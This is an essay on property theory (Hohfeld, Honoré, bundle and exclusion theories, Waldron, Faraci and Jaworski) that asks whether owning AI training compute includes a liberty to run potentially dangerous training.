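# Honoré's prohibition of harmful use and the ownership of compute

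## What ownership contains and what a training run uses

Honoré's prohibition of harmful use bars owners from using their property in ways that harm other members of society. It is the ninth of eleven items in a list of what ownership normally involves, which the jurist Tony Honoré published in 1961. He was thinking of everyday possessions such as umbrellas. Companies now own things that can affect far more people, including the machines used to train artificial intelligence.

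Suppose a company has lawfully bought 100,000 computer chips, the building that houses them and a large store of data, and plans to train an AI system that some people think could endanger the public. If its ownership includes the freedom to do that, a government that forbids the training takes something away from the company. Otherwise, the company still has everything it paid for after the ban, and its complaint has to rest on something other than ownership. Whether ownership includes that freedom depends partly on what training involves and partly on what "ownership" covers, which lawyers and philosophers have never agreed on.

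### What the company would be doing

In the AI industry, "compute" means both the chips and data centres that perform the calculations for AI and the processing capacity they supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the procedures that specify what the chips calculate).

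Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input such as a question into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers inside the network that govern this arithmetic. At the start they are more or less random, and so is the output. In a training run, the chips pass a batch of data through the network, measure how far the output is from the target, shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and move on to the next batch. After enough repetitions, the network can write computer code or generate an image. The finished weights make up the trained model, and the company can copy them to other machines and run many copies at once. Developers also adjust working models through further rounds of the same kind of calculation, which are training runs too.

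An illustration, with assumed figures, gives the scale. Say that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and "useful" leaves out whatever the chip could have done while it sat waiting for data. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the whole run comes to:

100,000 chips × (4 × 10^14 operations per second) × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

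A single chip at the same rate would need more than 24,000 years. A run of this size is therefore something that only a large assembly of chips can do, usually in one data centre with a great deal of electricity, and the owner of one chip could hardly raise the problem. (Not every worry about AI needs this scale. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models that are dangerous and need little compute among the difficulties for anyone who hopes to govern AI through its hardware.)

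The company's holdings also differ as property. Chips and buildings are physical, so an owner can lock people out of them. Data and trained models are much harder to control, as Sastry and colleagues point out, because they are easy to copy and one person's use leaves them intact for the next. The run occupies the chips for three months and wears them a little, but it leaves the data unchanged.

### One chip, four kinds of right

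In ordinary speech, the company has a "right" to use what it owns. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers used this word for four different legal relations, and legal philosophers still use the terms he proposed. He had a similar complaint about "property", which sometimes means the thing and sometimes the owner's legal position towards other people regarding it. His four relations concern the second meaning. Each holds between two parties, so a useful example is a company with a single chip, and a stranger.

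A claim-right places a duty on someone else. The company's claim-right that the stranger keep off the chip is equivalent to the stranger's duty to the company to keep off it. A liberty is the absence of a duty. The company is at liberty to run the chip because it owes the stranger no duty to leave it idle. Hohfeld called this a "privilege" and gave "liberty" as the closest synonym. A power is the ability to change legal relations, which the company exercises when it sells the chip or gives someone permission to use it. An immunity is protection against another person's power. The stranger can advertise the company's chip for sale, but he ordinarily cannot make the buyer its owner.

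| Relation | What the company has, with one chip | What the stranger then has | Opposite of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | The stranger must keep off the chip | Duty | No-right |
| Liberty | The company may run the chip | No-right | Duty |
| Power | The company can sell the stranger the chip, or permit him to use it | Liability | Disability |
| Immunity | The stranger cannot sell the company's chip | Disability | Liability |

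"Liability" in this scheme means only that someone else can alter one's legal position. It need not involve fault or money. A "disability" is the lack of a power, and a "no-right" is the lack of a claim-right, a lack that English has no ordinary word for.

The distinction between the first two rows matters most for AI training. Hohfeld illustrated it with a shrimp salad whose owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to stay out of his way. The man has a liberty to eat the salad, so he wrongs nobody by eating it. But he has no claim-right that the owners let him eat, so an owner who grips the dish so firmly that the man gets nothing does not wrong him.

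The same can happen with a chip. Suppose the company tells a visiting researcher that she may run her program whenever she finds the chip free, and promises nothing more. She has only a liberty to use the chip, which means that she does no wrong by using it. If the company's engineers then keep the chip busy all week, she has no ground for complaint. She would have one if she held a claim-right to use the chip, because the company would owe her a duty to leave it available. A claim-right is stronger than a liberty because other people do wrong if they prevent the use.

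An owner is normally better placed than the researcher, because the owner's liberty comes with claim-rights. Nobody may break into the building or carry the chip away. These duties protect the company's use indirectly, by ruling out the most obvious ways of stopping it. They do not create a general duty to let the use go ahead. A rival that lawfully buys up the district's spare electricity may bring the chip to a halt without breaching any of them. Hohfeld criticised Lord Lindley, an eminent English judge, for this mistake. Lindley had moved from a man's liberty to earn his living to a general duty on everyone else not to prevent it. Hohfeld replied that such a duty might be a good idea, but that somebody has to argue for it as a matter of justice and policy, because the liberty does not imply it.

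He also quoted, with approval, another judge's remark that when people say a man has a perfect right to fire a gun, they mean he is free to fire it so long as he infringes nobody's rights. A company that asserts a right to train a model may mean only that it is free to do so on the same condition, or it may mean that others have a duty not to stop it, and these two claims need different support.

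An owner can also lose one of these relations while keeping the others. In a second version of the salad story, the owner of the salad contracts with a neighbour never to eat it. He loses his liberty to eat it towards that neighbour, but he keeps that liberty towards everyone else, and he keeps his claim-right that the neighbour not eat it. Likewise, a company that owns a chip might promise the manufacturer never to use it for training. Training on the chip would then wrong the manufacturer, but the company could still exclude the manufacturer and everyone else from the chip.

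A law against a certain kind of training would do something similar on a larger scale. It would replace the company's liberty to do that training, if it had one, with a duty not to, and would leave its claim-right to exclude others unchanged. Whether a legislature can do this to an owner depends on the owner's immunities, which hold against particular parties. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner has an immunity against a neighbour who tries to sell his land, but not against a sheriff with a court order to sell it.

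The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), in its 2025 revision, applies the whole scheme to the ownership of a computer. The owner has a liberty to use the machine, a claim-right that others not use it, powers to waive or transfer that claim-right, and an immunity against others waiving or transferring it. Each of these is qualified. For instance, the owner has no liberty to use the computer as a weapon or to hack into someone else's machine.

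### Honoré's eleven incidents

Honoré's essay "Ownership" (1961), published in *Oxford Essays in Jurisprudence*, sets out which of Hohfeld's kinds of relation an owner normally has. Honoré called the items on his list the standard incidents of ownership, meaning the rights, duties and liabilities that normally come with owning a thing. *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (Hodgson, 2012) presented the essay to new readers half a century later. The descriptions below follow the summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property*, and the data-centre examples are added for illustration.

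1. The right to possess, or exclusive physical control: the company locks the server hall and decides who comes in.
2. The right to use: it runs its own calculations on the chips.
3. The right to manage, which means deciding who else may use the thing and how: it picks the customers who may run jobs on its machines.
4. The right to the income: it keeps the fees those customers pay.
5. The right to the capital, which covers consuming, wasting or destroying the thing: it may run the chips until they fail, or scrap them early.
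6. The right to security, an immunity against others taking the ownership over: a competitor cannot make the building its own by moving in.
7. Transmissibility: the company can sell the data centre, or give it away.
8. Absence of term: its ownership has no expiry date, whereas a tenant's lease does.
9. The prohibition on harmful use: it may not use its machines to break into a hospital's computer network.
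10. Liability to execution: if it cannot pay its debts, its creditors may be able to have the chips seized and sold.
11. Residuary character: when a tenant's lease of one hall runs out, the full use of that hall comes back to the company.

The company exercises the second incident, the right to use, when it carries out its own training run. If the run belongs to a customer, the company also exercises the third, the right to manage. The example under the ninth, the prohibition of harmful use, is deliberately easy because nobody disputes that breaking into a hospital's network harms people. A training run that might lead to harm later is a much harder case.

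Only some of the eleven incidents are advantages, and not all of those are claim-rights. Security is an immunity and transmissibility is a power. The ninth incident is a duty, which is the opposite of a liberty in Hohfeld's table, so it limits the liberty in the second incident. Diaz-Granados Prieto (2023), in *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’*, argues that lawyers have tended to conflate Hohfeld and Honoré under the phrase "bundle of rights". On this account, the two read together describe a group of rights, privileges, powers and immunities, along with the duties and other positions that correspond to them.

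Honoré offered the list as a description of the standard case of ownership, not as a strict definition, so a person may lack an incident or two and still count as an owner. For movable things like umbrellas, the standard case takes much the same form in many legal systems.

### Bundles and the two senses of "full"

The phrase "bundle of rights" comes from bundle theory, the view that ownership is a set of separable legal relations between the owner and other people rather than a single, simple right over a thing. Lawyers call these relations "sticks". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons why theorists have adopted the view. First, Hohfeld had shown that property can be divided into smaller parts. Second, people had come to own such varied things, from fisheries to company shares, under such varied rules that a single idea of property no longer seemed to fit them all.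 Third, some theorists feared that a strong, unified idea of property would obstruct taxation and environmental law.

Many bundle theorists go further and hold that no prior idea of property guides the law. On their view, a person's property is whatever sticks the law has given them. If one firm holds the building, a lender has a claim on the chips and a customer has the use of half the chips for a year, they would see little point in asking which of the three is the real owner. Hohfeld's analysis does not require this stronger view. Someone can accept that ownership consists of many relations and still think, as Honoré did, that a particular set of them makes up the normal case.

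"Full" ownership has two senses. Honoré's full liberal ownership means holding all eleven incidents, including the burdens, so a company that fully owns its chips has a duty not to use them harmfully as part of that ownership. Libertarian full ownership is the strongest control over a thing that is compatible with everyone else's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes it as "a logically strongest set of ownership rights" over the thing. This kind of ownership does not itself include a duty to avoid harmful use, and the limits on the owner come from other people's rights.

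The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "Full Liberal Ownership" for Honoré's list without the ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use, because most later theorists think the duty not to harm others binds people whether or not they own anything. Two writers can therefore both use the phrase with Honoré in mind and disagree about whether it includes the incident that bears most directly on a dangerous training run.

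The same encyclopedia contrasts bundle theory with full liberal ownership as the two major concepts of property in the past century. That contrast is misleading unless the writer states which sense of "full" is meant. Bundle theory describes how ownership is put together, while "full" describes how much of it somebody has, so a bundle theorist can consistently say that a company holds all eleven of Honoré's sticks. Bundle theorists in fact found his list a useful inventory. None of the three usages frees a full owner from limits on harmful use, although the contrast may suggest that those limits belong only to the bundle picture. Someone who argues that a company fully owns its chips, and may therefore train whatever it likes on them, still has to show that the training is not a harmful use, or that it violates nobody's rights.

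## Honoré's view that the limit is part of ownership

Honoré treats the prohibition of harmful use as a condition on the owner's freedom to use and manage a thing. In the essay, which Hodgson introduced for its Cambridge reprint, he writes that owners in mature legal systems may use and manage their things as they please so long as they do not harm other members of society. For example, a man may use his car freely, but he may not run his neighbour down with it or demolish the neighbour's gate. He may build what he likes on his own land, but not a building that collapses onto the land next door. He may let off fireworks on Guy Fawkes night, but not in a way that sets fire to the neighbour's house.

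The builder and the man with the fireworks presumably mean no harm, but the prohibition still applies to them. This matters for a company that trains AI models in order to sell them. The prohibition also leaves owners most of their freedom, since they may still drive, build and celebrate. Applied in the same way to a company with 100,000 chips, it would rule out particular training runs, or particular ways of conducting them, but leave the company free to train models in general.

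The car, the building and the fireworks are also easy cases because each has a victim who lives next door and damage that anyone can see. But Honoré adds that the man may not drive uninsured, which bears on whether risk counts as harm.

### Why Honoré listed a duty

Honoré knew that lawyers seldom mentioned such limits when they described ownership. He thought this was because the limits are so obviously necessary to an orderly community that people do not think of them as part of ownership. Without them, he wrote, ownership would be "a destructive force".

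The other incidents on Honoré's list show why the limit is part of ownership. An owner has claim-rights that keep everyone else away from the thing. Suppose a legal system gave landowners those claim-rights and put no limit on use. A man could build a tower that leaned over his neighbour's bedroom, and the neighbour would have no legal complaint and no right to enter the land to prop it up. Exclusion would make the danger worse, because the law would keep out the people with most reason to intervene. Similarly, outsiders who fear a training run may not enter the data centre and switch off the machines, so much of their protection depends on whether the owner has a duty not to use those machines harmfully.

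This is a good argument for putting owners under such a duty, but a weaker one for calling the duty part of ownership, because a general duty not to harm people would protect the neighbour equally well. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised this objection, and Honoré answered it in 2006.

Honoré also thought that eighteenth-century writers had put too much stress on individual rights and had described ownership as if only its advantages to the owner mattered, legally or socially. He offered his own analysis, which includes prohibitions and liabilities, as an attempt to correct that emphasis.

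The French jurist Louis Josserand had made a similar diagnosis in the 1930s. In *On the Spirit of Rights and Their Relativity*, he blamed the philosophers of the eighteenth century and the lawyers of the Revolution for an exaggerated individualism. To free people from the legal and economic constraints of the old monarchy, they treated rights as something a person has before and apart from society. On that view, an owner is like a sovereign in a fortress who answers to nobody for what he does there or why. Josserand called this a legend, arguing that French owners had always faced many restrictions in practice, especially over land.

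The French Civil Code of 1804 is the usual example of the absolute view, and Honoré quotes its definition. Article 544 defines ownership as the right to enjoy and dispose of things "in the most absolute manner", provided that one does not use them in a way that statutes or regulations prohibit. People who cite the article to support the sovereignty of owners tend to leave out the proviso. The drafters put the limit into the definition itself, so they were closer to Honoré than their reputation suggests. However, they described the forbidden uses as unlawful, while he described them as harmful, and this difference matters a good deal for new technology.

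### What a bundle of rights would leave out

By 1961 it had become fashionable to speak of ownership as just a bundle of rights. Honoré remarked that, taken literally, this would exclude at least two of his eleven items. He presumably meant the prohibition of harmful use and liability to execution for debt, which are burdens and not rights, even in a broad sense. The prohibition therefore belongs in the bundle only if the bundle can include duties as well as rights.

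A theorist who allows only rights into the bundle can leave out the duty and define the right to use more narrowly, as a liberty to use the chips in harmless ways. The company would have the same freedom under this description as under Honoré's.

People tend to drop the duty from the list, though, and leave the right to use unchanged. The buyer of a data centre then seems to acquire a liberty to do anything with it, and every later restriction seems to cut into that liberty. Honoré complained of roughly this distortion, and he avoided it by listing the limit alongside the right.

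Bundle theorists need not make the mistake. Stephen Munzer, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is one of the best-known defenders of bundle theory, and his bundle contains duties. Munzer (2011), in *A Bundle Theorist Holds On to His Collection of Sticks*, notes that most bundle theories include items that are not rights, even if "right" covers any advantage that the law secures for a person. He then restates the main lines of the account he had given in *A Theory of Property* (1990). The owner has:

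- claim-rights to possess, use, exclude, control, manage and receive income
- powers to exclude, sell, leave by will, pledge, waive and abandon
- liberties to consume or destroy
- an immunity from expropriation without compensation
- a duty not to use the thing harmfully
- a liability to execution, so that a court judgment against the owner can be satisfied

Munzer's list includes both burdens. He counts use as a claim-right, whereas Honoré treats it as a liberty, so Munzer's owner seems to have a stronger right to use a thing. But Munzer evidently saw no conflict between that right and a duty not to use the thing harmfully. Honoré's remark about dropping two items is therefore a fair criticism of the slogan "bundle of rights", but it does not apply to a bundle theory like Munzer's.

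Munzer's defence of the bundle metaphor does not rule out a legislature or another theorist taking the duty out again. He was replying to Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, American professors of property law who hold an exclusion theory, the view that the core of ownership is the right to keep others off a thing. They had objected that the metaphor lets people add and remove sticks more or less without limit and still call the result property. Munzer answered that removal has a limit, since nobody would call one or two items a bundle. That is true, but it only sets a minimum number of sticks. Someone could strike the duty not to use harmfully from his list and still have well over a dozen items left. If that particular duty has to stay, the reason must be something like Honoré's point about destruction.

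Exclusion theory does not treat the owner's duty to avoid harmful use as part of ownership. James Penner, whose work in the 1990s influenced Merrill and Smith, built his account of property around a general duty of non-interference, which falls on everyone except the owner. Munzer (2013), in *Property and Disagreement*, describes Penner as holding that our interest in using things justifies the right to property, while exclusion is the right's formal essence. An exclusion theorist can agree that owners must not harm people, but would look for that duty outside the definition of property.

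### A stronger claim about duties

David Lametti, then a law professor at McGill University in Montreal, thought this approach left out something essential. His *Property and (Perhaps) Justice* (1998) reviewed Penner's book and one by James Harris, an Oxford legal philosopher. Lametti praised both as descriptions of property but criticised them for understating the owner's duties, responsibilities and obligations. In his view, some of these stand on their own and others serve a society's goals. He called the whole group the "deon-telos" of private property, from the Greek words for duty and purpose.

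Lametti reads Harris and Penner as ultimately grounding property in rights, and those rights largely in personal autonomy, because people need control over things to make meaningful choices about their lives. He accepts this as a necessary part of the explanation but denies that it can explain the whole institution, because some features of property do not make sense as protections for anybody's rights.

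Lametti's deeper reason is that property law has a task other branches of private law do not. When one person injures another or breaks a contract, a court can take for granted who had what beforehand and correct the departure from it. Property law has to settle who has what in the first place. A society therefore has to keep asking why it allows private holdings, and Lametti thinks the answer is a moral one that shapes the rules.

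If he is right, and the case for letting one company control 100,000 chips rests partly on what other people gain from the arrangement, the company's ownership would naturally carry duties towards those people. These duties could go further than Honoré's prohibition of harmful use, which a company satisfies even if it leaves its chips switched off for ever. A duty that serves a social goal might require the company to do something useful with them. But the argument is too general to establish which uses are ruled out. Two people could both accept that ownership has a moral purpose and still disagree about whether a given training run defeats it.

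### Whether "harmful" means unlawful

Honoré's account of the right to use poses a difficulty for anyone who relies on the prohibition to argue that owners of compute never had a right to dangerous training. He calls the right to use a cardinal feature of ownership and says that limits do not make it less important, because the permitted uses form an "open list", while the limits are generally defined fairly precisely.

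Because the list of permitted uses is open, an owner may put a thing to a new use that nobody has approved or even thought of, and whoever objects has to point to a limit. For example, a person who bought chips designed for video-game graphics could train a neural network on them without first checking that a list of authorised purposes included it.

A company could use its compute for a new kind of training run that endangers the public but that no statute mentions. Whether its ownership included the freedom to do this depends on what "harmful" means.

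On a legal reading, a harmful use is one that existing law forbids. The new run is then on the open list, and the company is free to carry it out until a rule prohibits it. A later ban would narrow a liberty the company really had. On a moral reading, a harmful use is one that in fact harms or wrongs people, whether or not the law forbids it at the time. The dangerous run was then never on the open list, and a ban would only put into law a limit that already applied.

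Much of what Honoré says favours the legal reading. He describes the incidents that mature legal systems attach to ownership in the ordinary case, without saying what those systems ought to do, so his account can include only prohibitions that already exist. To show that every system limits harmful use, at least of material objects as opposed to copyrights or debts, he points to abuses that a legal system will not allow. And only legal rules could be "precisely defined" in the way he has in mind, since nobody has ever defined moral harm precisely.

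There is also some evidence that Honoré did not use "harmful" to mean just "unlawful". If he had, the ninth incident would nearly reduce to the rule that owners may not do what the law forbids, which is true of everybody and hardly deserves a place on his list. Honoré also concedes that people may disagree considerably about what counts as harm and how much inconvenience neighbours should tolerate from one another. That disagreement seems to be about harm itself, but lawyers also disagree about how far existing rules reach, so I would not put much weight on it.

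Honoré's reason for having limits is better evidence, because it applies as much to a destructive use that no legislature has noticed yet as to the car and the fireworks.

The two sets of passages are consistent if harm explains why legal systems limit owners, and the law determines which limits apply to an owner at a given time. The company could then have a legal liberty, but no moral liberty, to carry out the dangerous run. Honoré's incidents are legal ones, so his text supports the legal reading more strongly than the moral reading, which depends on his rationale for limiting owners.

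Even on the legal reading, the company can be liable for a use that no statute specifically bans, because existing law also includes general standards about damage to other people. A man whose firework burns down the house next door on Guy Fawkes night can be liable under those standards, even if no statute mentions the occasion. The same standards can cover a training run that nobody foresaw. Their role in the law also suggests that Honoré overstated how precise the limits are. A standard such as "do not damage your neighbour's property" is definite enough for a collapsing building but much less definite for a neural network.

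In French law, the proviso in Article 544 refers only to statutes and regulations, but Josserand cites rulings in which France's highest civil court also made the exercise of ownership conditional on not damaging another person's property. He connects these rulings with the doctrine of abuse of rights, under which a person can act wrongly while exercising a right he undoubtedly has. The older version of the doctrine required malice. Jean Domat, a seventeenth-century jurist, held that an owner could be liable for altering his property purely to hurt someone else, with no benefit to himself. Josserand says that by his own time the courts were asking whether the owner had acted against the social purpose of the right.

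A company that trains a model for profit would easily pass Domat's test. Under the later test, a judge would have to decide what the ownership of compute is for, and might reach an answer that no legislator had written down. On the legal reading, then, some new uses could be unlawful from the start, but the company may not find out which until a court has ruled.

Munzer and Lametti both build duties into property, but their views differ in how easily those duties could cover dangerous uses that no law yet forbids. Munzer starts from existing legal systems and aims at analytical clarity. He considers it a virtue of his scheme that it makes few if any moral or political commitments, and he separates analyzing property law from proposing reforms to it. It would be odd for a duty in such a scheme to forbid what no legal system yet forbids. Lametti holds that the source of property rules is ultimately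 moral, which leaves much more room for saying that ownership never included a right to a dangerous use.

Someone who wants to use Honoré's account to argue against a new and dangerous kind of training must therefore show that a general legal standard already covers the training, or argue that an owner's entitlements depend on what the law ought to forbid. Honoré's description of legal systems does not include that second premise.

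## The view that the limit binds everyone, owner or not

Honoré's motorist may not run down his neighbour with his own car, a borrowed car or a stolen one. In *The Right to Private Property* (1988), Jeremy Waldron objects on this basis that the ban on stabbing has nothing to do with ownership, since it is wrong to push a knife between someone's shoulder blades whoever owns the knife. *To Inspect and Make Safe* (Faraci and Jaworski 2014) quotes his conclusion that such prohibitions are "general background constraints on action" and not rules of property. A background constraint is a duty that binds everyone, whether or not they own the thing they act with.

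To apply the objection, suppose a criminal takes over the company's 100,000 chips and carries out the training run that the company had planned. If the run endangers the public, it does so whoever is in charge, and the criminal does wrong by conducting it. He also wrongs the company by using its chips without permission. If the company conducted the run itself, it would avoid only the second wrong, because owning the chips entitles it to use them but does not excuse endangering the public.

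Faraci and Jaworski make the same point with an example. Nobody would accuse Paul of stabbing Mary and then add, as a further wrong, that he used his own knife. If anything, they say, it might be worse for him to use Mary's.

Owners are no freer on Waldron's view than on Honoré's, but we have to look for the limit somewhere else. Instead of starting with the restrictions that mature legal systems place on owners, as we can on Honoré's view, we have to ask what anyone may do to other people, which we can't learn by studying property.

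### Bans on everyone and bans on owners

James Harris distinguished laws that apply only to owners from bans on using things in certain ways that apply to everyone. In *Reason or Mumbo Jumbo*, a lecture to the British Academy, Harris (2002) calls the universal bans "property-independent prohibitions". He was replying to the American law professor Bruce Ackerman, who objected to talk of "owning" things because the law never lets one person use a thing in any way he pleases. Harris said he had never met anybody, lawyer or not, who thought it did. He observed that no admirer of private property believes a man may beat his neighbour to death with a mattock (a tool like a pickaxe) just because he owns it.

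Harris contrasts these bans with property-limitation rules, such as a rule that landowners may not build or cut down trees on their land without permission from a public agency. The rule presupposes that the landowners, as owners, could otherwise have done these things. It takes nothing from a stranger, who would have been trespassing anyway if he had built there.

Harris explains that someone who says "I own that rubber duck" may mean that he can do what he likes with it. This freedom is open-ended but subject to any applicable property-limitation rules, and Harris describes the property-independent prohibitions as "always excepted". A limitation rule therefore restricts a freedom that the owner would otherwise have as owner. A general ban on violence restricts no such freedom, because nobody supposes that buying a mattock gives the buyer a freedom to hit people with it.

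Laws about AI training could take either form. A law might forbid anyone to do a training run above a certain size without a licence. This would be a property-independent prohibition, because it would apply equally to a company that owns its chips, a customer who rents them and a criminal who hijacks them. Another law might forbid data centre owners to let unlicensed customers use more than a certain number of chips at once. This would restrict owners as owners, because only someone who controls a data centre could give customers that permission.

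A government could pursue much the same aim through either law, so the classification depends partly on drafting. A legislature that wants to avoid the charge of interfering with ownership can address its ban to "any person", even though the ban would affect hardly anyone without a very large number of chips. Harris's distinction is therefore a poor guide to how much a law burdens owners. It is more useful for asking whether the reason for a law has anything to do with ownership. If the reason for banning a training run is the danger to other people, that reason applies to whoever conducts the run.

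Honoré replied to this line of criticism in 2006, in a book of essays in honour of Harris. Faraci and Jaworski quote the main passage. Honoré argued that ownership carries duties in all modern societies, and probably did in nearly all ancient ones. A landowner, for instance, has duties towards people who come onto his land. Honoré also pointed to the law of nuisance, which covers activities on one piece of land that spoil the enjoyment of another. It restricts landowners in particular, on the assumption that an owner would otherwise be free to let his smoke drift over the neighbour's garden. Honoré wrote that treating such duties as foreign to ownership makes the analysis "one-sided", a complaint he had also made about eighteenth-century writers.

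This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ownership involves no duties at all. When a landowner sells up and moves out, the buyer takes over the duty to visitors. By contrast, a man who sells his knife does not pass on his duty not to stab people, and he is still under it himself. But Waldron's target was the ban on harming others, and for deliberate harm Honoré's reply leaves the objection standing. Faraci and Jaworski say as much: even if some duties belong in an account of ownership, the ban on stabbing is still redundant there. (They also admit to being attracted to the idea that ownership is a pure privilege, so a one-sided account suits them. Readers without that leaning have less reason to be satisfied with one.)

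The company with the chips has duties of both kinds. If it sells the data centre, the buyer takes over the duties to prevent fires in the building and keep criminals from using the machines. The company still has a duty not to conduct a dangerous training run, and that duty would apply to anything it did with chips it rented the next day.

### Ownership as keeping others off

Waldron's objection removes one item from Honoré's list, while the exclusion theory of Penner, Merrill and Smith places even the right to use outside the core of ownership. In the simplest version of the theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to most exclusion theorists, ownership puts a boundary around the thing, and others have a duty not to cross it without the owner's consent.

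This duty covers less than one might expect. A passer-by may look at a garden and copy its layout at home, because he has not entered it. Lord Camden, an eighteenth-century English judge, held that looking is not trespass. A landowner who pumps up the groundwater on her own land can cause the land next door to collapse without crossing any boundary, and legal systems disagree about whether this violates her neighbour's property right.

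On this theory, the owner has a bare liberty to use the thing, and other people's duty to keep off it protects that liberty only indirectly. Simon Douglas and Ben McFarlane defended a strict version in "Defining Property Rights" (2013). They argued that other people's duty not to interfere physically with the thing distinguishes an owner, and that the freedom to use it is not a distinctive part of the owner's right.

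On this view, when a company buys chips, everyone else comes under a duty to the company to leave them alone. The company does not acquire a right to train a chatbot, forecast the weather or do anything else in particular with them. It is free to do these things as long as it has no duty not to. If a dangerous training run would breach a duty to the public, the company has no liberty to carry it out, even though it owns the chips.

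Exclusion theory thus implies that owning chips never included a right to use them for dangerous training, but unfortunately it implies the same about safe training. If a law forbade the company to switch its chips on for any purpose, the company could still keep everyone else out of the building. By this theory it would retain the whole core of its ownership, though most people would think it had lost nearly everything worth having.

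Critics have made this complaint in several ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Mossoff argues that the emphasis on exclusion draws attention away from use, which is more fundamental. Larissa Katz objects that exclusion theorists describe what property means for the people who do not have it. Some legal evidence also supports the critics. A post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues that nuisance law protects an underlying right of owners and occupants to use their land as they like, although only against unreasonable interference from outside. If someone blocks the only road to a data centre without entering it, the owner may well have a legal complaint about interference with use.

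Katz proposes that an owner has a superior power to set the agenda for a thing, so that other people's activities have to fit in with the owner's. Dorfman (2010), in *Private Ownership*, doubts that this accounts for all the cases. He cites *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, in which a Wisconsin court upheld the right to exclude even though what the outsider did could hardly have conflicted with the owner's plans. But Dorfman does not side with the exclusion theorists either. He thinks an account based on exclusive use explains ownership as a kind of possession and so misses what is special about ownership, since people who merely possess a thing can often exclude others from it too.

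Exclusion theorists can reasonably reply that exclusion most needs a justification, because it places duties on everyone except the owner. They can also reply that anyone who defines property by protected uses has to choose which uses to protect, whereas a right to exclude leaves that choice to the owner. Penner can add that people's interest in using things justifies property, so a law against all computing would defeat the purpose of owning chips. That seems right to me, but by saying so he would concede that judging whether the law has treated an owner badly requires looking beyond the right to exclude.

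The dispute over whether ownership includes use matters less for dangerous training than for safe training. Harris includes use, describing ownership interests as open-ended privileges of use combined with powers to control and transfer the thing. But he excludes generally prohibited acts from what owners may do, so his account gives a company no right to a dangerous run either. A person who supports a ban on dangerous runs can therefore accept that ownership includes use. If the state forbids a harmless run, Harris could say that this takes away part of what the company had as an owner, while a strict exclusion theorist would have to object on other grounds, such as the value of liberty in general.

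### How owning a thing can make it more dangerous

Stabbing is an easy case for Waldron because Paul does it on purpose. Most people who worry about AI training are worried about harm that nobody intends. Faraci and Jaworski give an unintended version of the example, in which vibrations from a passing truck shake Paul's knife loose, and it falls and stabs Mary. We might well hold Paul responsible, depending on how precariously the knife was lying and how often trucks go by. We might do so even if a guest had left it there, apparently because the knife is Paul's.

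Waldron's objection is weaker here, because a duty to make sure that this particular knife does not fall on anyone does look like an owner's duty. A defender of Honoré could read "harmful use" broadly, to include leaving one's property in a dangerous position, and keep the ninth incident for such cases.

Faraci and Jaworski reject this defense. They argue that calling a duty part of ownership explains very little, and that people who disagree about whether the duty exists will just insist on different definitions. They also doubt that anyone can define "harmful use" so that it covers the cases in which we hold owners responsible and no others. An American student once fell through his high school's skylight while trying to steal a floodlight, was left quadriplegic, and sued the school, which settled. Many people found the lawsuit outrageous, and Faraci and Jaworski think the school was not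 morally responsible at all, although it owned the skylight.

Faraci and Jaworski look for a more general duty that would explain why owners are responsible in some cases but not in others. Honoré suggested in 1999 that a duty to prevent harm can arise because a person has done something that creates or increases a risk, or because they occupy a role, such as parent, innkeeper or landowner. Faraci and Jaworski think that the increase in risk is enough, and that owners have the duty because becoming an owner usually increases the risk to other people.

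Faraci and Jaworski argue for this through a series of examples, starting with a lake that nobody owns. For his research on fish, John pours in a chemical that he knows is poisonous to humans. Bill comes to a similar lake, tests the water before drinking and finds that it is already tainted. Both men know that other people may drink there. Perhaps both should warn them, but if somebody falls ill, we are quicker to blame John, because he made the water dangerous and Bill only knows about the danger. Faraci and Jaworski infer a conditional duty that applies to everyone: whoever creates or adds to a danger must do what he can to stop it from hurting people.

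In the next example, Patricia stands on a bridge between two cliffs. A boulder teeters on the edge of each cliff, and someone is walking below each boulder, too far away to hear a warning. She has a reason to stop both boulders if she can. Only the eastern boulder is on her land, and Faraci and Jaworski think she would bear more responsibility for a death under that one. But she did not put it there and may never have touched it. If responsibility comes from adding to a danger, they have to explain how she added to this one.

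Their answer uses the example of a time bomb in the middle of a room. Anyone can disarm it by pressing a large red button, until somebody surrounds it with a force field that keeps people away from the button but will not contain the blast. If the bomb then goes off and hurts people, the person who put up the field is partly responsible, even if he neither made nor armed the bomb, because he stopped everyone else from disarming it.

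Faraci and Jaworski claim that ownership is a force field of this kind. The barrier is moral, since other people could physically walk up to Patricia's boulder but would be wrong to do so without her permission. Anyone, including the walkers below, may check that the western boulder is secure, but only Patricia may check the eastern one. Because her ownership prevents others from protecting themselves, she acquires a duty to inspect the boulder and make it safe.

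This duty is a general duty about risk, of the kind Waldron had in mind, rather than an incident of ownership. Owning a dangerous thing is one way of coming under it. How much the duty requires depends on the danger. A person who keeps a thousand firecrackers in a shed on a large farm has to do less to meet it than one who keeps them in a city apartment building.

### An objection about bombs in private houses

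Ownership can also make people safer. If someone keeps an unarmed bomb at home, other people's duty to stay out of the house stops them from setting it off by accident. The bomb would be more dangerous lying unowned in the street. Faraci and Jaworski heard this objection from several people, and they agree that taking ownership can decrease risk as easily as increase it.

They think such cases support their view. They call a harm external if a thing can cause it without anyone violating the owner's rights in that thing, and internal if it can happen only when someone does violate them. The harm is external if the bomb explodes and injures someone walking past the house, and internal if it explodes when a burglar tries to juggle it. Ownership typically increases the risk of external harm, because passers-by cannot come in and check the bomb, and reduces the risk of internal harm, because most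 people obey the duty to stay out. We hold owners responsible for the external harm but not the internal one, as we would expect if responsibility came from increasing risk. This account also explains the reaction to the student on the skylight.

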